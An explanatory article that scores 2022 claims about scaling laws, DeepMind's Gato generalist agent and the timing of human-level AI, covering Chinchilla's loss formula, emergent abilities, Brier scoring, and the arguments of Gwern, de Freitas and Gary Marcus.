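# How well 2022 claims about scaling and generalist agents held up

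## The claims of 2022 and how to score them

In 2022 AI researchers, critics and forecasters argued in public over whether larger neural networks would lead to human-level AI, whether a single network could learn every kind of task, and when human-level AI would arrive. They wrote before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year, and some of their predictions can now be checked. Their record matters for AI safety because people who plan for advanced AI have to decide whose expectations to trust. Human-level AI is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Authors defined AGI differently, so each claim has to be scored by its own author's definition where there is one.

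### What AI could do in mid-2022

The best-known system was GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI that continued whatever text a user typed in, writing fluent prose. DALL-E 2 made pictures from written descriptions, and Google's laboratory DeepMind had built Gato, one network that handled many kinds of task. A language model that DeepMind published in March 2022 scored 67.6%, a record at the time, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from history to law. Guessing earns 25%, ordinary human raters averaged 34.5%, and experts about 90%.

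Language models' fluent writing hid many of their weaknesses. In *Technical Performance* (2023), a chapter in Stanford University's yearly survey of AI, Stanford HAI warned that the systems of 2022 could confidently give untrue answers. It also reported that language models still struggled with complex planning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described a more everyday failure in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), published in Nautilus. He and the computer scientist Ernie Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person with a cold who absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by writing that the person drinks it and dies.

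*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives a rough measure of how little these models could do unaided. Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled professionals on software tasks, then found the task length at which each AI model succeeds half the time. For GPT-3.5, released in March 2022, that length was about 36 seconds. (OpenAI had withdrawn the original, so the researchers tested a model the company advertised as equivalent.) The figure is how long the task takes a skilled professional, not how long the model could run alone.

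### Parameters, tokens and loss

Much of the argument in 2022 depended on a few technical quantities. A neural network contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and training sets their values. A language model processes and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the model is given a huge body of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

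Researchers track progress in pretraining by measuring the loss, where lower is better. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, averaged over all tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. If the probability were always one in ten, the loss would be 2.30.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For a network with N parameters that trains on D tokens, it is about 6 × N × D. Running the network on a token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, for a total of six. A developer with a fixed amount of compute must therefore choose between a larger model and more training text.

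### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts a model's loss from its size, data and compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks at OpenAI ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and found that loss fell along a power law in each of the three quantities, as long as the other two were not limiting it. Under a power law, every doubling multiplies the loss by the same factor. For parameters that factor was 0.95, so each doubling of a model's size cut its loss by about 5%. The gains were small and expensive, but their regularity made people willing to bet large sums on the next model.

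The OpenAI group also advised developers to use most of any additional compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. At DeepMind they trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, the size of the adjustments that training makes, which normally shrinks over the course of a run. The 2020 experiments used one schedule for every run, so a reading taken partway through made short training look worse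 than it would have been with a schedule of the right length. Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their own runs in this formula:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because no model can predict text with certainty. The term A/N^a is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^b is the loss added by training on a finite number of tokens. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

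To test the idea, the DeepMind group trained a model, Chinchilla, with roughly the same compute budget as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. The formula gives the following for both models, with each entry rounded separately.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens, D | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Floor, E | 1.690 | 1.690 |
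| Penalty for finite size, A/N^0.34 | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for finite data, B/D^0.28 | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.993 | 1.937 |

Gopher's penalty for too little text, shown in the data row, is nearly five times its penalty for limited size, so more parameters could do little to lower its loss. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, which adds 0.031 to the predicted loss, but its extra text subtracts 0.088. The net reduction of a little under 0.06 means that Chinchilla should give the correct next token about 6% more probability on average. Chinchilla used slightly more compute than Gopher by the 6 × N × D rule, but this does not explain the result. With 1.2 trillion tokens, which would make the budgets equal, its predicted loss is still only 1.944.

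The trained model's results supported this. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and did worse on four. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the comparison. They had only two comparable runs at that scale, and Chinchilla also used a better training algorithm, which by itself lowers the loss.

The published constants turned out to be off as well. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in one of DeepMind's charts and fitted the formula again. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, which one of DeepMind's lead researchers later confirmed, and rounding had made the errors worse. With the corrected constants, the formula gives a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla is still ahead, but by less than half as much. The floor also rises from 1.69 to 1.82, so Chinchilla's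 remaining room for improvement shrinks from about 0.25 to 0.16.

The practical advice still held up. The refit and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) both put the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about one for Gopher. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio minimises loss for a given training budget, but that developers often train a small model on far more text because it costs less to run afterwards.

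It is less certain how far the formula can extrapolate. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to small training runs and tested it on runs with up to 50 times the compute. The formula's predictions got worse as the gap widened. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats a scaling law as "a local empirical model" rather than a universal theorem. Marcus made much the same criticism in 2022 when he compared scaling laws to Moore's law, the decades-long trend in computer chips that arguably began to slow.

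### From loss to abilities

Even with a perfect forecast of loss, no one would know what a model can do. The formula has no terms for arithmetic, planning or truthfulness, and in 2022 these did not improve as smoothly as loss did. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, where performance jumped.

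One of their cases shows how a reasonable but pessimistic diagnosis can fail. The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it at full size, and its developers suggested that the design of the network or its training objective might be to blame. Chinchilla failed too. But about two years after GPT-3, Google's PaLM scored well above chance with 540 billion parameters and the same basic design.

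Some of the suddenness comes from how the tests are scored. If a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, a model can improve steadily well before its score rises. Wei and colleagues found that loss on six such tasks fell while accuracy stayed near chance, but they still could not predict the model size at which an ability would appear. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the later work, describes such jumps as harder to predict than other gains, though not entirely unpredictable.

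The scaling laws directly supported predictions of roughly what loss a model would reach with a given amount of training compute. Claims that larger models would reason, do a person's job or reach AGI, and claims that they never would, also depended on how loss relates to ability. The evidence on that was limited in 2022.

### What makes a claim checkable

Scoring a prediction requires knowing what was supposed to happen and by when. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious within five years deep learning is going to do better". That claim can be scored by checking whether deep learning read medical scans better than radiologists by 2021. Hinton's 2020 remark that "deep learning is going to be able to do everything" can't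 be scored this way, because it has no deadline and no finite list of successes could confirm it.

Claims are easier to score when they include numbers, because nobody has to argue about what they meant. In 2021, a panel of 73 forecasters predicted the best MMLU score any model would reach by certain dates. On average, they expected 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla's score of 67.6%, published in March 2022, exceeded both forecasts.

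Five verdicts cover the cases.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Held | The stated outcome happened by the stated date. |
| Held in part | The claim had several parts, and only some of them came true in time. |
| Failed | The date passed without the outcome, or something happened that the claim ruled out. |
| Open | The date lies beyond December 2026, and events have not settled the matter early. |
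| Too vague to score | The claim lacks a clear outcome or a date, or its wording fits any result. |

A prediction that comes true late counts as a failure, with the delay noted, because otherwise any prediction of progress would eventually count as correct. An undated claim is too vague to score until events settle it. For example, a claim that a method could never do something fails once the method does it.

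Claims by one author on one page can receive different verdicts. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a list of expectations for the following two years, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2022) predicted that the largest technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give users direct access to their models. That prediction failed within a year of ChatGPT's release. Gwern also wrote that a successor to Gato "may or may not" show remarkable generalisation, which no outcome could contradict.

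### Scoring probabilities

The five verdicts suit flat predictions that something will happen. Many forecasters give a probability instead, and a 10% forecast is not simply wrong when the event occurs, since about one in ten such events should occur. These forecasts are usually graded with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The score is the squared difference between the forecast, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst.

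Suppose in 2022 one forecaster gave an event a 10% chance, another gave it 60%, and it happened. The 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81. The 60% forecast scores (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16, which is much better. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

One event proves little, though. Suppose both forecasters had given those same odds for ten similar events, and only this one happened. The cautious forecaster would then average 0.09 and the bold one 0.34. Squaring the error also gives forecasters a reason to be honest, because a forecast equal to the event's true chance has the best expected score. Few people who argued about AI in 2022 made enough numerical forecasts for an average to mean much, and a good or bad score on two or three questions may be luck.

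### How a record goes wrong

Surprising results look inevitable in hindsight. Gwern recalls that when the GPT-3 paper came out in May 2020, people scoffed at the cost of so large a model for moderate gains, but half a year later researchers were saying they had expected it all along. Gwern was a strong supporter of scaling, and this is a recollection rather than a count. Even if its details are wrong, a prediction should get credit only if its author published it before the event, in words that readers at the time would have understood as we do now.

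Rewording a claim is harder to catch, because opponents do it as readily as defenders. Marcus answered Hinton's prediction by observing that by 2022 "not a single radiologist has been replaced". But Hinton's five-year deadline applied to how well machines would read scans, which a count of jobs does not test. The same article gives better evidence against the prediction: by 2022 most experts had found machine learning for radiology harder than it looked, with people and machines complementing each other's strengths. On that evidence, the prediction failed as worded. Gwern's page avoids rewording by leaving the original text untouched and adding later comments in brackets. In one of them, Gwern calls the forecast about the technology companies "the most important wrong prediction", then argues in its defence that nobody could have foreseen ChatGPT's effect. Even if that is true, the forecast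 still counts as a failure.

People also remember predictions selectively. They repeat Hinton's line about radiologists because it was vivid and came from a famous scientist, while hardly anyone quotes the panel's MMLU figures. Luck distorts reputations too. If a hundred people guess at random on five yes-or-no questions, about three will get all five right, and they will seem prescient to anyone who never hears of the other ninety-seven. It helps to score whole lists of predictions where they exist, including the dull items, and to be wary of a reputation that rests on one striking call.

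Most claims in 2022 came from three groups. Supporters of scaling expected larger models, trained with more data and computation, to lead to AGI without a fundamentally new method. Sceptics such as Marcus expected scaling to hit limits that could be overcome only by adding other components, including the explicit symbols and rules of older AI. Forecasters tried to put dates and probabilities on AGI by extending measured trends and pooling many people's judgements.

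## The view that scaling would deliver AGI

In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a neural network that could play video games, caption photographs, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. Language models had already given supporters of scaling evidence that larger networks kept improving, and they could now point to Gato as evidence that the same approach might extend to physical action. Within days Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind who had overseen the project, declared on Twitter that the game of reaching AGI was over.

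Gato was a generalist agent, a single system that acts in many kinds of tasks and settings. Researchers had often used one network design for many games, but they usually trained a separate copy for each game. Gato used the same 1.2 billion parameters for all its tasks.

### How Gato turned every task into tokens

Gato is a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, so it processes sequences of tokens. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Generalist Agent* how they converted each kind of data into tokens.

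- Text becomes tokens in the usual way, with numbers from 0 to 31,999.
- An image becomes a series of square patches, 16 pixels on each side, in reading order. A small extra network turns each patch into a list of numbers that the transformer can process.
- A button press, or any other choice from a fixed set, becomes a whole number from 0 to 1,023.
- A continuous quantity, such as the torque (turning force) on a robot's joint, goes into one of 1,024 equal bins between −1 and 1. The bins have the numbers 32,000 to 33,023.

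For example, a torque of 0.3 falls in bin 665 and becomes token 32,665. Sensor readings can be much larger than 1, so the DeepMind team first compressed them with this formula:

F(x) = sign(x) × log(100 × |x| + 1) / log(25,601)

A reading of 1 becomes about 0.45, and a reading of 10 becomes about 0.68. The logarithm gives small readings finer resolution. The interval from 0 to 1 gets about 233 bins, while the interval from 1 to 10, though nine times as wide, gets about 116.

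Each moment of a game or robot task then becomes a series of observation tokens, a separator and the tokens for the action that followed, with the moments arranged in chronological order. When Gato controls a game or robot, it produces the next action one token at a time, and ordinary software converts those tokens into a button press or a set of torques. The resulting observation is added to the end of the sequence, and the cycle repeats.

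### Learning by copying experts

Gato's training resembled the pretraining of a language model, with one change. The loss counted only some of the tokens:

loss = − sum over all tokens of m × log p(token, given all earlier tokens)

The mask, m, is 1 for text and recorded actions, and 0 for images and sensor readings. Suppose a game screen fills 20 patches and the recorded player then presses one button. Only the button press counts towards the loss. If the network gave that button a probability of 0.25, the step adds 1.39 to the loss. Gato therefore learned to predict what a skilled player would do, but got no direct training in predicting what would appear on the screen next.

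The skilled players were mostly other AI systems. DeepMind trained specialist agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns through trial and reward, and recorded what they did. Gato then learned to copy the recordings. The team found it best to keep only the episodes that reached at least 80% of the specialist's top sustained score. Reed and colleagues noted that Gato could in principle learn by reinforcement too, but they did not try it. As built, Gato could learn most of its tasks only after someone had solved them by other means.

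DeepMind also used a prompt to show Gato which task to perform, since two tasks can involve the same robot arm and sensors but have different goals. The team added an excerpt from another episode of the same task to the front of a quarter of the training sequences. Half of these excerpts came from the end of an episode, where the goal was often visible. At test time the prompt was a recording of a successful attempt.

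A prompt could identify a familiar task for Gato but did little to teach it a new one. Gato could process only 1,024 tokens at once, and one observation with images could take more than a hundred, so a prompt often held only a few moments of a demonstration. In early tests on new environments, prompting Gato with a demonstration did not significantly improve its performance. GPT-3 was famous for learning tasks from a few examples in its prompt, but Gato could not do this for physical or game tasks.

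Gato was small for its time because it had to send the robot a new command every 0.05 seconds, and a larger network would have been too slow. Even with 1.2 billion parameters, it took about 0.01 seconds too long. It was trained on about 524 billion tokens over about four days. Its training compute, estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, was roughly one eighty-fifth of GPT-3's. Supporters of scaling could reasonably say that Gato had tested training one model on many kinds of task but had barely tested the effect of scale.

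### What Gato could do

DeepMind counted 604 tasks in Gato's training. Eight were collections of text and images, and the other 596 were control tasks such as games and robot movements. On the control tasks, a score of 0% meant random behaviour and 100% meant matching the specialist's performance. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of them. Its average score varied widely between environments.

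| Environment | Tasks | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI, following written instructions in a grid | 46 | 93.2% |
| DeepMind Lab, exploring 3D spaces | 254 | 91.4% |
| Meta-World, using a simulated robot arm | 45 | 87.0% |
| Sokoban, pushing boxes in a puzzle | 1 | 68.0% |
| Control Suite, moving simulated bodies, with exact positions as input | 30 | 63.6% |
| Atari video games | 51 | 30.9% |
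| Control Suite, with camera images as input | 28 | 26.3% |

Gato's headline task count makes its training look more varied than it was. DeepMind Lab supplied 254 of the control tasks, four versions of the Control Suite supplied 110, and 38 more involved walking and hopping bodies with different sets of limbs. Together these make up two-thirds of the total. Gato was also weak at conversation. Reed and colleagues describe its replies as often superficial or factually wrong, and they picked their printed examples by hand.

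Training on many tasks also seemed to make Gato worse at Atari games. It matched or beat the average human score on 23 of them, while a network of the same size that the DeepMind team trained only on Atari beat the average human on 44 of 51. On the remaining seven, the specialist agents that supplied the training data were below human level. The team concluded that a larger Gato might close the gap, since a generalist has to share its parameters among many tasks. That is plausible, but the result fits equally well with the possibility that learning unrelated tasks together hurts performance at any size, and only training a larger generalist could show which explanation is right.

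The direct evidence on size came from three networks, with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. After training on the same number of tokens, the larger networks scored better on average across the control tasks. Three sizes can show a trend, but they are weak evidence for a forecast over several orders of magnitude. The networks were also scored on tasks that were in their training data.

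### Whether one skill helped another

For the scaling view, whether Gato showed transfer, the gain or loss on one task from training on others, mattered more than how many skills it had, because a single network could hold hundreds of skills without any of them making the others easier to learn. To test for transfer, the team kept four tasks out of the training data and then gave the network a few demonstrations of each. They used the 364-million-parameter version to save compute, and compared several kinds of pretraining with no pretraining.

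| New task | Result |
|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a moving cart | Pretraining on everything worked best. Text and images alone gave no benefit. |
| Assembling parts with a simulated arm | Pretraining on everything worked best, by a smaller margin. Text and images alone made performance worse. |
| Collecting apples in the right order in a 3D space | Pretraining on other 3D tasks was already nearly enough for a perfect score. Text and images alone also helped. |
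| Atari boxing | No form of pretraining helped. A network that started from scratch seemed to do better. |

Learning from text and images hurt performance on the assembly task, an effect researchers call negative transfer. Reed and colleagues suspected that boxing gained nothing because its screen looks so unlike the rest of the training data. They thought the apple task might have benefited from photographs because its simulated scenes look fairly natural.

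The most impressive figure came from a real robot. All of Gato's stacking data had shown a red block going onto a blue one. The researchers spent 2 hours and 45 minutes recording 500 demonstrations of a person guiding the robot to put blue on green. They then trained Gato further on these demonstrations and some simulated examples, after which it succeeded in 60% of attempts. A network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded in 1 of 200 attempts, or 0.5%.

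This shows that pretraining helped a great deal, but not which part of it helped. Gato had already trained on about 387,000 simulated stacking episodes and 15,700 real ones, and the other network had trained on none. An experiment in the paper's appendix separates the causes better. It used a closely related stacking test in simulation to compare 364-million-parameter networks with different pretraining, and the network trained only on stacking did best overall. Reed and colleagues inferred that Gato might not be using what it had learned from text when it adapted to robotics.

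Gwern suggested in May 2022 that scale might still improve transfer, because a network that has to master so many tasks must first memorise a great deal about each, and general skills begin to help only later. If so, weak transfer in a small network is not evidence against transfer in a large one, but Gato's results also could not do much to confirm the scaling view. They showed that many skills could coexist in one network, and gave patchy evidence that distant skills helped each other.

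The paper's hypothesis was more modest than the debate around it. Reed and colleagues proposed that one agent could become capable at a large number of tasks, and could then learn many more from a little extra data. They expected to achieve this by increasing data, compute and parameters while continually adding new kinds of task. They wrote that no agent could be expected to excel at every imaginable control task. They concluded that scaling up and refining the same basic approach could produce "a useful general-purpose agent", but did not say that it would produce AGI.

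### "The Game is Over!"

De Freitas went further on 14 May 2022, opening a thread that The Next Web printed with "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He was replying to Tristan Greene, a columnist there, who had argued that Gato was no step towards AGI and compared it to a console that stores 600 games.

According to the same post, models still had to become bigger, safer, more compute-efficient and faster at producing output. They also needed "smarter memory", more modalities (kinds of input and output, such as sound or video), "INNOVATIVE DATA", and training both on recorded data and through live interaction. De Freitas wrote, "Solving these scaling challenges is what will deliver AGI." He said these problems needed research, and gave the example of S4, a network design that handles very long sequences.

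So de Freitas was not claiming that a larger Gato would be enough. Several items on the list, especially memory, might require new methods, which scaling in the usual sense does not. Even Gary Marcus, who named the view "Scaling-Uber-Alles" and attacked it in his newsletter, conceded that the name was not entirely fair because de Freitas knew that size alone would fail.

In the thread, de Freitas did rule out the need for research on the explicit symbols of older AI. He called symbols tools in the world, and said "big nets have no issue creating them and manipulating them". He also said that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was right, but didn't say about what. Al-Sibai, in *Google Says It’s Closing in on Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, took this to mean Sutskever's suggestion that some neural networks might already be "slightly conscious". The thread doesn't show whether that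 reading is correct, but its argument about scaling doesn't depend on it.

Much of this context disappeared as the story spread. De Freitas had presented the thread as an opinion, and DeepMind had not said it was on the verge of human-level AI, but a headline in the Independent attributed that claim to the company (Cuthbertson, 2022, *‘The Game is Over’*). The same article reports that when the researcher Alex Dimakis later asked how far Gato was from passing a Turing test, in which a person tries to tell a machine from a human, de Freitas answered, "Far still." In other replies he called safety "probably the biggest challenge we face". Three months later Henney (2022), in *Scaling False Peaks*, was still answering the claim that AGI had become "a simple matter of scaling".

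### Why supporters expected scaling to work

The strongest case for scaling came from Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay that was prompted by GPT-3 and predates Gato. The "strong" version of the hypothesis, as Gwern defined it, is that once researchers have a network design that works in much the same way across tasks, they can simply train larger and larger versions, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks at once.

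The main argument concerns what a model must learn to predict text. Gwern measured error in bits per character, which is the loss calculated with base-2 logarithms and averaged over characters. A model that assigns equal probability to all 256 byte values has an error of 8 bits. Learning how common each letter is lowers this to about 5 bits, and learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. Gwern put human performance near 0.7 bits, with a gap of more than 0.4 bits still to close.

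Once a language model has learned spelling and grammar, the remaining improvements in its predictions look tiny but require much more ability. In a sentence of about 70 characters, a model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" for a person already named adds one bit to its loss, or less than 0.02 bits per character. Remembering that someone in a story died ten sentences ago affects the average even less. Yet errors of this sort are most of what is left, so further progress has to come from something like understanding. A model that predicted every text as well as a person could also do any job that consists of writing text.

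Gwern also offered an explanation for why large networks would learn general rules instead of memorising their data. There are a million possible sums of two whole numbers below 1,000, for example. A network can lower its loss at first by memorising some of them, but with enough examples, a procedure for addition takes up less room than a table of answers. On this account, small models trained on small datasets learn shortcuts, which become less efficient than general rules as the models and datasets grow.

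In the essay, Gwern conceded that even if a perfect predictor of text had to be intelligent, no affordable amount of training might get close to perfection. Gwern listed several ways the approach could have failed: the necessary text might not have existed, the network design might have stopped improving, or the model might have gone on absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. The argument had "never struck me as convincing", Gwern wrote, until GPT-3 showed the gains continuing at a scale where Gwern had expected them to fade.

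One figure in that case overstates GPT-3's improvement over GPT-2. Gwern reported that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number uses base-2 logarithms and the second uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the drop was about a quarter. The correction makes GPT-3's new abilities look more surprising, because they came with a smaller fall in loss, but it also suggests that progress takes more compute. Under the essay's formula, a further thousandfold increase in compute would bring the loss to about 1.24. Gwern answered "I don't know" to the question of what such a model would be able to do.

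Gwern also thought a text predictor would be only part of AGI. In the essay, he calls GPT "a big part" of the picture and imagines far larger models, trained on video and robotics as well as text, at the centre of an agent that learns and plans by reinforcement. De Freitas described something close to this two years later. Both expected to need engineering and some research, but denied that anyone had to discover a separate ingredient for reasoning.

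#### The argument from history

Supporters also appealed to the record of AI research. De Freitas's thread endorsed Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, though it called his lesson sweet rather than bitter. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) had argued from 70 years of research that general methods that use computation win in the end, "and by a large margin", because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as if the amount available were fixed, which would make building human knowledge into a program one of the few ways to improve it. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and the general method overtakes the hand-built one. In computer chess, a standard example, brute-force search on specialised hardware beat programs that relied on knowledge of the game, as Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in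 2026* recounts.

This history is good evidence about which methods to pursue, but much weaker evidence that AGI is near, because a method can beat all its rivals and still fall short of human ability. The chess example also involved search rather than neural networks, so the history favours general methods as a class, not transformers in particular. Henney also objected that scaling usually succeeds up to a point, after which a system needs a different organising principle. For example, nobody builds a company the size of Amazon by enlarging the spreadsheets that a small business can run on.

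The Atari-only network outperformed Gato, but this result doesn't contradict Sutton's argument. The network had the same general design as Gato and no built-in knowledge of Atari, and differed only in its narrower training data.

#### OpenAI's bet

OpenAI had staked its strategy on the scaling view. Gwern quotes Sutskever as saying that the ideas behind the success of large neural networks already existed, but researchers lacked data, computation and, finally, "conviction" that existing methods would work with enough of both. Sutskever was describing past success, but his account also explains why OpenAI was willing to pay for GPT-3 when others were not. In 2020, Gwern thought DeepMind held a weaker belief, that AGI would need a series of new algorithms, each of which could then be scaled. De Freitas's thread was striking partly because it came from DeepMind.

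Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ridiculed Marcus's 2022 argument that scaling would not reach AGI without new architectures, according to Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. The ridicule shows that Altman sided with the scaling view, but it can't be scored as a prediction.

### What they have said since

De Freitas later left DeepMind for Microsoft. Microsoft AI's profile *Nando de Freitas* (January 2025) describes him as a vice president working on systems that understand and generate images, films and games. He calls AI "the most transformative thing that humanity has experienced since language" and says that everything will change. In the profile, he neither defends nor retracts the 2022 thread. Marcus writes that de Freitas never replied to his criticisms of it.

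Others have moved further from the simplest version of the view, at least in Marcus's telling. Altman said in 2026 that he would bet there is another new architecture to find that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on the networks before them. Marcus presents this as a concession that AGI requires such a breakthrough. Altman's statement is weaker than that, since someone can expect a better architecture without thinking AGI requires one. Still, it fits poorly with ridicule of a critic who had called for new architectures.

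In *Game over for pure LLMs*, Marcus also counts Sutton among those who have turned away from relying on large language models alone. That would be consistent with *The Bitter Lesson*, which defended general methods and made no predictions about language models.

### The claims in checkable form

The table lists the main claims with whatever deadline their authors gave.

| Claim | Made by | Deadline | What would settle it |
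|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on all tasks, including dialogue, will rise with parameters, data and compute | Reed and colleagues | None | Results from larger generalist models |
| Scaling up and refining Gato's approach can produce a useful general-purpose agent | Reed and colleagues | None | An agent built in this way, though "useful" has no definition |
| Solving the listed scaling problems will deliver AGI | De Freitas | None | AGI, which the thread does not define |
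| Reaching AGI does not require research on symbols | De Freitas | None | Whether the first AGI depends on a separate symbolic component |
| Larger networks will keep developing more sophisticated behaviour | Gwern | None | A long series of larger models without new abilities would count against it |
| Many benchmarks like WinoGrande, a test of common sense, will fall by 10 trillion parameters | Gwern | None, but a limit on size | Scores of models up to that size |
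| General methods that use computation beat methods built on human knowledge | Sutton | Slightly longer than a typical research project | Comparisons between the two in many fields |

None of these claims includes a date. The Next Web reported that de Freitas saw AGI coming "within our lifetimes", but those words do not appear in the thread. Gwern's remark about benchmarks is the easiest to score because Gwern specified a test and a size, but Gwern said it came from reading the graphs by eye.

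De Freitas's main claim is much harder to score, partly because it has no date and partly because he counted better memory and new kinds of data as scaling problems. If AGI arrives after some major invention, a supporter could say the invention solved one of these problems, and a critic could say it supplied what scaling lacked. His claim about symbols is less open to this kind of dispute, since it would fail if AGI turned out to need a separate symbolic system that networks could not develop for themselves.

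## The view that scaling would not be enough

Gary Marcus had argued for much of his career that AI needs the explicit symbols that de Freitas dismissed. He published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, two months before DeepMind presented Gato, and answered de Freitas's thread soon after it appeared. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also thought that scaling would fall short. He had shared the Turing Award with Hinton for work on deep learning and, unlike Marcus, expected neural networks to learn the missing abilities without explicit symbols.

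### Marcus's case for adding symbols

Larger models predict words better, but Marcus argued in his Nautilus article that word prediction does not measure comprehension. Gwern thought that near-perfect prediction would require understanding, but had conceded that such prediction might never be affordable, so the loss curves could not show who was right. Marcus also doubted that the curves would keep falling, which is why he compared them with Moore's law.

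His next premise was that neural networks fail on cases unlike their training data. Marcus thought deep learning, which recognises patterns, worked best where mistakes do little harm. His phone could find a rabbit photo he had never labelled, and it mattered little that it sometimes mixed up baby pictures of his two children. Mistakes in driving are more serious. Marcus described a Tesla in self-driving mode that failed to recognise a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of a road, so the human driver had to take over. According to Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, the system could recognise people and stop signs separately, but not in this combination. More data helps only to a limited extent, because a thousand kinds of object can form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three.

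Marcus gave newer examples that May in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*. DALL-E 2 had trouble with a request for a red cube on top of a blue cube, and an older model did better. He wrote that such failures had not changed in kind since 1988, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Steven Pinker pointed them out in separate articles. If they had persisted through so much growth in data and parameters, more growth might not remove them either. The worry is reasonable, but a collection of striking errors can't show whether errors were becoming rarer, and Marcus gives no error rates in either of his articles.

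Marcus's remedy was symbol manipulation, which ordinary software does all the time. It uses codes that stand for things and procedures that operate on those codes as algebra does. Given x = y + 2 and y = 12, a program substitutes 12 for y and gets x = 14. The same procedure works for any value of y, whereas a network that learned sums from examples may be reliable only near those examples. Marcus cited work by Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues, who found that language models did arithmetic more accurately when the numbers appeared often in their training text. Gwern expected large enough networks to learn the general procedure, but this result suggests that the models of 2022 had not fully done so.

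Marcus noted that neural networks already contain something like symbols, because they represent each word by its own list of numbers. He thought they lacked the algebra-like operations needed to manipulate those symbols.

Marcus had a dramatic example in the 2021 NetHack Challenge, where AI systems played a 1987 dungeon game that generates a new dungeon every time, so players can't memorise the layout. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by about three to one. This supports Marcus's point about novelty, but the winner used rules written by people who knew the game. Sutton's argument also allows for early wins by programs built on human knowledge. The contest is weak evidence about language models, since the entrants were game-playing agents.

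Marcus wanted hybrid systems, which join a neural network to explicit symbols and rules, rather than symbols alone, which had done poorly at recognising images and speech. People have already written down much of what they know, from recipes to history, and he thought it foolish to make a network relearn everything from scratch. Language models weaken this argument, since they are pretrained on that sort of text. He also expected hybrids to be easier to inspect and verify. His examples of hybrids included DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with a search through possible moves. It shows that a hybrid can excel in a narrow field, but not that AGI requires one. Marcus wrote only that AI would "very likely" need to return to symbols.

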